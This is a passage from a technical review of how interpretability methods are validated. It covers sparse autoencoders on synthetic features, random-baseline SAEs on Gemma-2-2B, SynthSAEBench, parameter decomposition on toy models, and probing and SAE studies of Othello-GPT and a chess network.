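An SAE can fail to recover hierarchical features even when it has enough latents to represent each one separately. Suppose f₁ stands for "dog" and f₂ for "golden retriever", which occurs only when "dog" does. For a golden retriever, x = f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one latent for each feature activates both at strength 1, so its L1 penalty is 2. Another SAE could point its second latent along f₁ + f₂ and keep the "dog" latent inactive for golden retrievers. It reconstructs x just as well with one latent at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The "dog" latent now means "dog, but not golden retriever",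 an effect called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a family of SAEs between these two, reconstruction stays perfect while the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases.

A constant offset in the activations can also produce dead latents, which never fire. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) reproduced this effect with synthetic data in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose one number in every activation is about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A latent that starts training with a weight of −0.01 on that number begins 10 below zero, and the rest of the activation can hardly ever raise it above zero. A latent that never fires receives no training signal. When checked on 100,000 samples, the share of latents that start out dead is approximately Φ(−4.26/γ), where γ is the size of the average activation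 relative to its variation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share approaches one half as the offset grows. Subtracting the average activation first removes the problem. The offset varies greatly between real models, and Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but more than 70 per cent on the protein model AlphaFold3.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left out correlation, hierarchy and offsets. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and had about 20 features present in each activation. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time on average, so its settings matched the data. They compared four architectures, which differ mainly in how they decide which latents may fire:

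- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so some activations can use more than k and others fewer.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents. The smallest group has to reconstruct the activation alone, which encourages it to learn common, general features.

In the first version of the data, all features occurred at the same rate. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet these three SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always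 predicting the average.

The second version used very unequal rates, from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. All four architectures now explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They did not test this explanation. BatchTopK's much worse performance is surprising because it can adjust to the number of features present, which varied between activations.

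### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

When some features occur much more often than others, an SAE can explain most of the data while missing most of the features. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 7 per cent of features account for half of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. A recovery rate that counts every feature equally is therefore lower than the share of activity that the SAEs explain, but the SAEs may still miss a rare feature that someone is looking for.

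This can't explain the failure with equal rates, where the crowded space is a more likely cause. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Using that direction removes 0.35², or about 12 per cent, of the squared length. If each further direction removed 12 per cent of what was left, 20 of them would explain

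1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.92

of the total, although none of the directions had anything to do with the true features. An ordinary SAE chooses its latents all at once, so it can't exploit random directions this efficiently, but it has the advantage of being able to adjust them.

Theory also gives little reason to expect SAEs to recover the features in general. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified SAE with at least as many latents as there are features generally fails to recover them unless they are so sparse that more than one is almost never present at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training method that adjusts each latent's threshold does recover all the features if the data follow the paper's statistical model and meet certain conditions.

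The crowding of 3,200 features into 100 dimensions also weakens the claim by Korznikov and colleagues that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. Correlation and hierarchy among the features would make it harder, but language models have thousands of dimensions, so even a very large number of features can overlap less than these do.

### Random baselines on a real language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so an SAE trained on real activations can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues instead trained SAEs on real activations with a part fixed at random values, and checked whether these scored worse than normal SAEs on the usual metrics. If a partly random SAE scores as well as a normal one, a high score can't show that an SAE has learned the model's features.

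They used three such baselines. In the first, the latents' directions were random and never changed. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the weights that determine when each latent fires were random, and training could adjust only the thresholds and the directions. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, an average of 160 of them active at a time, on layer 12 of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B.

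| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Firing weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy with which the best single latent identifies a property such as the language of a text, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing the language it says people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict when the latent fires. On this test, the SAE with directions kept near random scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

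Across two language models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines "match" them is too strong. The only baseline in the table that matched them on causal editing was the least random one. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction r is almost perpendicular to any given feature f. A latent along 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the limit and still has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. Such partial alignment may be enough for a good score, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the latents have practically no chance of aligning fully with a given feature.

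They tightened the limit to 0.95, which caps the similarity with a perpendicular feature at about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. This is better evidence that the scores barely depend on finding the right directions. A related experiment randomised the language model instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE quality metrics were broadly similar for random and trained transformers.

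### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, to include the complications that Korznikov and colleagues left out. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. The features occur at very unequal rates, up to 40 per cent. To create correlations, the generator draws a random number for every feature, with some features' numbers tending to be high together. A feature occurs if its number exceeds a threshold set by how often that feature should occur.

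The benchmark also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 family trees. A child feature can occur only with its parent and never with a sibling, and it is stronger when its parent is stronger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they assume that SAEs on language models are always too narrow as well, so they regard hedging as part of the test.

They trained five architectures, including the original L1 type and Matching Pursuit but not plain TopK. Five of their results repeat patterns already reported for SAEs on language models:

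- Matryoshka SAEs found the best features despite poor reconstruction. They had the highest one-to-one match with the true directions (MCC) and the highest F1, about 0.88.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor features.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally, between the other two.
- All SAEs did worse than supervised probes, which reached an average F1 of 0.97.
- Allowing more latents to fire raised recall and lowered precision.

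Scoring explains part of the gap between the latents and the probes. Each probe had labelled examples and a threshold tuned for the best F1, whereas a latent counted as firing whenever its value was above zero. The agreement between BatchTopK and JumpReLU is also less independent than it looks, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings to perform well on synthetic data. Still, data unlike real activations would be unlikely to produce all five patterns by coincidence, and the contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit persisted when the researchers varied the correlations and deepened the hierarchy.

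Matching Pursuit SAEs have poor features because of how they select latents. They pick the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on the remainder. The calculation above used the same procedure, which worked well even with random directions and works better the more crowded the space is. With 4,096 random directions and 25 steps, the same rough calculation gives an explained variance of about 0.19 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.72 in 256.

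Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the corresponding pattern in trained SAEs when they varied the number of dimensions over this range. As the features became more crowded, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved but its MCC and F1 fell, while the other architectures' reconstruction got worse. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features, and suggest this is why more flexible ways of selecting latents have had difficulty outperforming the simple one.

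Flexible selection may be less harmful once the directions are known. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that holding the directions fixed and recomputing the strengths separately for each activation recovered the true strengths better in experiments on synthetic data with up to 12,288 features.

### Conflicting verdicts on architectures

Matryoshka was the best architecture for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and among the worst for Korznikov and colleagues. The data alone can't explain this, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. They report the mean maximum cosine similarity between true and learned features, for two settings of k, the number of active latents:

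| Architecture | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Part of the difference may come from k. The data contain about 34 features at a time, so one setting of k is well below the true number and the other is about three times that number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead tried values from 15 to 45. They also found that Matryoshka SAEs have many nearly dead latents when k is low, and they added a training term to revive them.

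The scoring methods differ too, but this probably makes the conflict larger. If the SAEs again had 3,200 latents, an average over all 16,384 features could not reach 0.83, so the average must be over latents. Such an average is always at least as high as MCC for the same SAE, because MCC does not let two latents share a feature. Yet the three weaker architectures scored at most 0.50, while 35 SAEs that Chanin later trained with the benchmark's recommended settings had MCCs between 0.56 and 0.79. Those 35 included the same three architectures, so the most likely explanation is that the SAEs were trained differently. A fair comparison would train plain TopK and the other architectures with the benchmark's recipe.

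Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's advantage as an artefact of their simple data, because partly random TopK SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma. The Gemma result doesn't support this, since by their own argument the scores used there can't show whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK's lead on SynthSAEBench is also evidence against their explanation.

### Which common scores track recovery

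Synthetic data can also test the scores that researchers use when the true features are unknown. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection for language models. Three could be adapted to SynthSAEBench:

- Sparse probing measures how well a few latents identify a property.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a probe for that class more than probes for related classes.
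- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on data in which two properties always coincide, such as being a doctor and being male. It removes the latents tied to the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin ranked the 35 SAEs by each score and compared each ranking with the ranking by MCC. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Chanin ran the probing test with 1, 4 or 16 latents and the other two tests with 10, 100 or 500.

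| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well. It also passed a control test on rare features that a 4,096-latent SAE is unlikely to represent, where its correlation with MCC was at most 0.23. But it doesn't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. Probes using 16 latents identified single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy on nearly all the SAEs, even though the SAEs' MCCs varied widely.

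TPP did not correlate with MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents, and its correlation on the control features was higher, at 0.42. SCR looks acceptable at 10 latents, but it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above an artificial one that Chanin had given the exact directions and strengths of the 4,096 most frequent features. On Gemma, when the test removed 500 latents, both scores fell during training, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. Chanin advises against using either metric.

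The other scores that Korznikov and colleagues used on Gemma, for descriptions and causal editing, can't be validated in this way because they require real text or a real language model. Their probing result is compatible with Chanin's, because a score can rank trained SAEs correctly even if a partly random SAE comes close to them, especially when the score is noisy. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the one with fixed random directions was 0.029, which is below the 0.035 that Chanin estimates is needed for a reliable difference between two single runs of the one-latent probing test on an SAE for the same layer of Gemma. Repeating the comparison with a newer version of the test would be more informative, because it uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and a difference of 0.004 is enough to be reliable.

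### The assumption behind the data

All these tests assume that a model's features are directions and that each activation is a sum of a few of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard synthetic data as the best case for SAEs because it fits this assumption exactly. SAEs still fail on it, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso place the bottleneck in the architectures and their training. People often defend poor results on language models by saying that the features may not be linear. The experiments show that non-linear features aren't needed to explain the failures, but they leave open whether the features of language models are linear.

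The random directions are a further simplification. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that which features overlap in a trained network depends on the network, the training loss and how the features are distributed. The compressed Tracr model, for example, overlapped positions that never occur together. In SynthSAEBench, two features that often occur together are as likely to overlap as two that never occur together. The review therefore treats successful recovery as evidence only that a method works on data generated in the chosen way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how strongly they are correlated.

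Some features may not be single directions. A network could represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A circle needs two dimensions, and an SAE could cover it with three, seven or twenty latents. MCC could not be used to tell which number is right, because it requires a list of true directions and a circle doesn't have one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add such curved features to their benchmark, though they expect them to be hard to score. They also suggest generating data under several theories of representation and checking which theory's data makes SAEs train most like they do on language models.

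## Small networks trained on games and algorithmic tasks

Networks trained on small, fully specified tasks use their activations to compute something, unlike synthetic activations, which only test whether a method recovers chosen features. The tester knows the right output for every input and, in a board game, the exact position after every move. But nobody designed how the network solves the task, so any description of its internals used to check a method's results is partly a guess.

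### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a network so simple that the guess is fairly safe. It compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W has one column for each feature. With five features in two dimensions, the columns often form a regular pentagon. Suppose the columns have length 1 and only one feature is present, at strength 1. The reading for that feature is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the readings for the other two are −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU turns the four wrong readings into zeros. It also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, which can be fixed by making the columns longer.

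Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used this network to test Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. APD looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, and any one input should need only a few of them. In the toy model, an input with only the third feature uses only the third column of W, and setting the other columns to zero barely changes the output. The expected components are therefore five matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition produce at most two components for a matrix with two rows, so they can't find these five.

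APD estimates from gradients which components matter, and the user has to choose how many stay active. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both steps with random ablations. Their method, SPD, learns to predict the importance g of each component for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies the component by

g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

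A component with importance g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. Training penalises changes in the output and high values of g, so a component should keep a high importance for a given input only if the network needs it for that input.

Both methods were scored on how well the best-matching component reproduces each column of W. A perfect score is 1 for both direction and length.

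| Toy model | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the right directions but made the components too short. SPD got both direction and length almost exactly right. The scores don't penalise extra components, but in the smaller model 15 of SPD's 20 components had shrunk to almost nothing, leaving the expected five.

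Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted a step that passes the hidden numbers on unchanged. A method that rewards only sparsity could keep dividing this step into finer pieces, one for each kind of input. In the two-dimensional model, SPD split it into two pieces, the minimum, whereas APD failed to find the expected components.

### A toy model with the wrong answer key

Braun and colleagues built a harder test, the compressed computation model. It takes 100 inputs, mostly zero, and must output x + ReLU(x) for each with only 50 neurons. A simple strategy is to give 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this, so it seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The methods were expected to find one mechanism per input, and both APD and SPD split the weights leading into the neurons this way.

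In the weights leading out of the neurons, APD found about 100 components, while SPD found a single component with 50 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues had not known which answer to expect. They preferred SPD's because it matched the network's computation more closely and agreed better with an unpublished theory, and they attributed APD's answer to a poorly chosen setting. SPD also produced roughly one component per input when its penalty on importance was too high, though its outputs then matched the network's less well. These may be good reasons to prefer one decomposition, but they rely on the methods to determine the correct answer, so the result can't also count as a test of the methods against that answer.

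The larger problem was the network's apparent success. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, whose first version appeared in June 2025, traced it to an accident of the architecture. The model represents its inputs as fixed random directions in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and these directions overlap slightly. Suppose the directions for inputs 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.03. When input 1 is 1 and input 2 is 0, the residual stream alone gives output 2 a value of 0.03, and the neurons have to cancel it. If E is the matrix of directions and I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged, the neurons must produce

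ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

The second term was not part of the intended task. When Bhagat and colleagues removed it, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. For an input spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the simple strategy, which ignores half of the inputs, has an error of 1/12, or 0.083, per input. The error of a network trained with M rose to this level as soon as training continued without M.

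Other results point to M. When random matrices replaced M, larger entries lowered the error, up to a point. The neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions that M amplifies most. Bhagat and colleagues have not fully worked out how the network uses M, and their figure for the simple strategy is exact only when M is zero. But if the network were sharing 50 neurons among 100 ReLU functions, it should have kept its advantage when M was removed. Braun and colleagues had suspected that the model differed from true computation in superposition, so they gave it a separate name.

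A wrong answer key can reverse the result of a test. Suppose the key lists one component per input, but the network organises its computation around the 50 directions of M. A method that returns one component per input will then score well, while a method that reports the 50 directions will score badly. Repeating the test with other random seeds would not reveal the error, because every run is scored against the same key.

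Some of the evidence for SPD still holds. Its components connected each input to the neurons with nearly the same weights as the trained network, and that comparison doesn't depend on what the network was assumed to compute. The results on the toy model of superposition are also unaffected. But if the compressed computation model doesn't perform computation in superposition, success on it can't show that a method handles such computation.

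The next version of the method was applied to a language model with 67 million parameters, whose inner workings are not known in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ablate the supposedly unimportant components in the most damaging combination they can find, since random ablation can miss the few combinations that do harm. They note that no earlier application of SPD had measured how well the output holds up under such ablation. They consider components that meet all their requirements strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

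### Two ways to add on a clock

Even a correct description of the task may fit several algorithms. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so on a 12-hour clock 5 + 9 = 2. The "clock" and "pizza" algorithms for this task both represent each number as an arrow from the centre of a circle, with 5 at 150° and 9 at 270° in this example.

The clock method adds the angles. 150° + 270° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. A network that stores each arrow as a cosine and a sine can do this by multiplying:

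cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The pizza method averages the two arrows, which requires only addition. For angles A and B, the average arrow lies along the angle (A + B)/2 and has length cos((A − B)/2), where a negative length means it points the opposite way. The table shows three sums with the same answer.

| Sum | Angles | Direction of the average arrow | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 |
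| 5 + 9 | 150°, 270° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 120°, 300° | none | 0 |

The first two arrows point in opposite directions along the same line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the circle divides into pairs of opposite slices, and the network only has to identify which pair the arrow falls in. The method fails for 4 + 10 because the arrows cancel. On a clock with an odd number of hours, no two arrows are exactly opposite, so both methods can give the right answer for every sum.

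Someone who knows only the task could write either the clock or the pizza method into the answer key. If the key contains the clock and the network uses the pizza, an interpretability method that correctly reports averaged arrows is marked wrong. Both algorithms produce the same output labels, so the tester needs a measurement on which they differ. For example, the signal in the pizza method is weak when the two numbers are almost opposite, whereas its strength in the clock method doesn't depend on the distance between them.

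### The board inside Othello-GPT

In a board game, the tester can look for the state of the board, which is more definite than an algorithm. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

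The network has eight layers and 512 dimensions. It was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The data did not include the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It could not have just memorised the games, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

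Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares. That was only slightly better than on a network with random weights, where the lowest error was 26.7 per cent. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares in the best layer of the trained network, but on about 25 per cent in the random one. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

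To test whether the network uses this information, they also picked a square and edited the activations at the last move until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the edit in every later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the old board. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's N most likely predictions, counting the legal moves missing from the predictions and the illegal moves among them.

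| Board after the edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

After the edit, the predictions almost always fitted the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The probe had been trained only to recognise discs, so this is strong evidence that the representation affects the network's moves.

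Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later showed that linear probes can read the board after all, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) recount in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. The network's representation of the board is linear when the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

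Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for a disc of the player about to move, −1 for an opponent's disc and 0 for an empty square. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, so any weight that helps a linear probe detect black on one turn has the opposite effect on the next. Giving the probe whose turn it is as an extra input doesn't help, because a linear probe can only add that input to the first number. Recovering the colour requires multiplying the two, which a nonlinear probe can do.

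The size of the original error fits this explanation. Li and colleagues note that always guessing "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong half as often, 23.5 per cent of the time. The linear probes on the trained networks were wrong 20 to 25 per cent of the time, so they had probably learned where the discs were but little about their colours.

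Karvonen and colleagues also checked the same network, using only activations from just before white's move, where "white" always means "mine". Linear probes on these activations scored 0.99 out of 1.

Both sets of labels describe the board correctly, and a program can convert one into the other if it knows whose turn it is. The negative result came from the tester's choice of labels. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that such mismatches are common because what networks learn often doesn't match the domain's natural variables. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence about a network unless the tester has also tried other ways to describe the same state.

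### Scoring sparse autoencoders against the board

Karvonen and colleagues used the board to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on features that a network had learned by itself. They studied Othello-GPT and a network with the same architecture trained on 16 million human chess games. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time. They trained more than 500 SAEs on each network's activations after the sixth layer.

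The answer key is a list of properties that a computer can check, such as "there is a white knight on f3". It has one property for each combination of piece type and square, which gives 768 for chess (8 × 8 × 12) and 128 for Othello (8 × 8 × 2). For chess, the list also includes strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing a more valuable piece).

The first score, coverage, measures how well single latents match single properties. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. F1 then measures how well it detects the property:

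coverage = average over properties of the highest F1 that any latent reaches at any t

The second score, board reconstruction, allows several latents to share a property. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every latent that has a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present if any of its latents is on:

reconstruction = average over positions of F1(predicted board, actual board)

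Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ greatly. Suppose two latents detect the knight on f3 without false alarms, but each is active in a different half of the positions with the knight there. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67, so the property contributes 0.67 to coverage. Together the latents detect the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect.

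The table gives the best results for pieces on squares.

| Game and score | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe on the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs captured most of the board, but usually not with one latent per piece and square. The random network is a useful baseline because even a useless detector has coverage above zero. For example, a latent that is always on has an F1 of 0.4 for any property present in a quarter of the positions.

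The linear probes show that the activations contained the missing information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probes were also trained on labelled examples of every property, whereas the SAEs were trained without labels. The gap therefore measures what an SAE user would miss, but some of it may come from latents that represent real properties missing from the researchers' list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects their own knowledge of the games.

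They also used the scores to test a new way of training SAEs, called p-annealing. The usual L1 penalty makes the latents' strengths too small and doesn't directly count how many latents are active. P-annealing changes the penalty during training:

penalty = λ × (f₁^p + f₂^p + …), with p falling from 1 to 0.2

Here, the f's are the strengths of the latents and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose an SAE can represent something with one latent at strength 1 or with two latents at strength 0.5. At p = 1, the penalty is 1 for both options. At p = 0.2, it is still 1 for the single latent but 2 × 0.5^0.2, or about 1.74, for the pair, so training favours the single latent. Starting with a low p tends to trap training in a poor solution, so the method lowers p gradually. It also adjusts λ to keep the overall strength of the penalty about the same.

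SAEs trained in this way had better coverage than SAEs with a constant L1 penalty and performed about as well as Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and need 50 per cent more computation each time they run. In some cases they preserved the network's predictions better, so the board scores and the usual measures did not always rank the SAEs in the same order.

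SAEs with 8,192 latents also had higher board scores than those with 4,096, while the usual measures showed no difference. Karvonen and colleagues take this as evidence that their scores detect real improvements. That is plausible, but coverage is calculated from the best latent for each property, so a larger SAE is also more likely to match one by chance.

### From features to circuits

A tester can use the board to check what a latent represents, but not how the network computed it. He, Ge and colleagues tried to trace the computation in a smaller Othello network, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained SAEs on the output of every attention layer and MLP, and worked backwards from a latent to the earlier latents that contributed to it, without replacing any activations.

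In attention layers, the contributions simply add up if the attention weights are held fixed. MLPs are harder because each neuron applies a nonlinear function. He and colleagues treat this function as a gate multiplied by the neuron's input, and keep the gate at the value it had:

contribution of a latent = its share of the neuron's input × gate

With a ReLU, the gate is 1 if the total input is positive and 0 otherwise. If two latents contribute 3 and −1, the total is 2, so the gate is 1 and each latent's score is its contribution. If they contribute 2 and −3, the total is −1, so the gate is 0 and both latents score zero, even though the second is the reason the neuron is off. The method can therefore miss inhibition, which matters in a game where a network has to rule out illegal moves.

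The latents that He et al. found form a plausible sequence across the layers. In the first layer, some respond to a move on a particular square, including the direction in which it flips a disc. Latents in the middle layers describe the current state of squares. He et al. report that they used SAEs to find every type of feature that earlier probing had found. Researchers can use the rules of Othello to confirm the labels of these latents, but they have no independent record of the connections between them, so they can't check the circuits against a known answer, as is also the case for GPT-2.

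### A world model or many local rules

A network that can track the board and choose legal moves may have learned a general model of the game, or it may have learned a large collection of rules that each cover a few squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reviews evidence for both explanations.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks treat a position the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. A network trained on championship games did not. It accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same position. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. When they replaced even a small fraction of the championship network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude more generally that a network can predict legal moves and encode the board almost perfectly while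 probably relying on memorised statistics.

The championship network, however, is a poor example of near-perfect performance. In the original tests by Li and colleagues, its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and even the best nonlinear probes were wrong on 9.4 per cent of squares. It was also trained on about 110,000 games, compared with 20 million for the network trained on random games. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about the random-game network, which most later studies use.

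Studies of that network's components support a more local account of how it works. Lin and colleagues, in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), found a neuron that fires after a move traps certain discs and updates the network's representation of the board to flip them. Singh and colleagues described neurons using logical rules about the board and found that the neurons that check for trapped discs were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

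These findings are consistent with the evidence for an internal board, because many local rules could jointly keep an accurate record of the board and others could use that record to identify legal moves. The results of the edits to impossible positions are also consistent with both accounts, since a rule that depends only on the squares in one line would still work if the rest of the board were impossible. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree and suggests that networks often combine locally reliable fragments instead of relying on a few general principles. On the evidence so far, this description fits Othello-GPT better than either a single general rule or pure memorisation.

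The dispute matters for testing because the two accounts imply different standards for what counts as a correct finding. A tester who expects one general procedure for finding legal moves would count a neuron for a single row as a fragment or an error, although it may be a complete part of the network's solution.

### Detecting broken rules

After earlier work on the state of the board, Cao and colleagues studied the rules that change it. They divided illegal moves into three classes: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. Othello-GPT assigned little probability to illegal moves, though the total rose during the game to 7.1 per cent at move 58. Li and colleagues counted only the top prediction, so the much lower error rate they reported is compatible with this result.

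Linear probes on the activations could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three classes apart. They did worst at separating legal moves from moves to occupied squares.

Probes need labelled violations, so Cao and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next. If z(t) is the list of activations at move t, then

step(t) = length of z(t) − z(t − 1)

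g(t) = −[step(t) − usual step at move t] ÷ usual spread

The detector compares g over four moves starting at t with g over the four moves before:

score(t) = √2 × [average g from t to t + 3 − average g from t − 4 to t − 1]

A high score means the steps became shorter than usual from move t on. If they are of normal length before move t and one standard deviation shorter from then on, the score is 1.41.

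Applied to raw activations, the detector scored an illegal move higher than a legal one in about 68 per cent of random pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did better on illegal moves that trap no discs (76 per cent) than on moves to occupied squares (60 per cent). Applying it to SAE latents instead raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent for a Gated SAE, the best of eight types. Several other types also improved on the raw activations.

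The signal is real but weak. The scores of legal and illegal moves overlap heavily, and the detector needs the three moves that follow a suspected violation, so it can't flag a move as soon as it is made. A shorter step also doesn't explain how the network represents a broken rule. Cao and colleagues found a correlation but did not test whether changing the activations would make the network break a particular rule, which they leave to future work.

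## Shared benchmarks on pretrained language models

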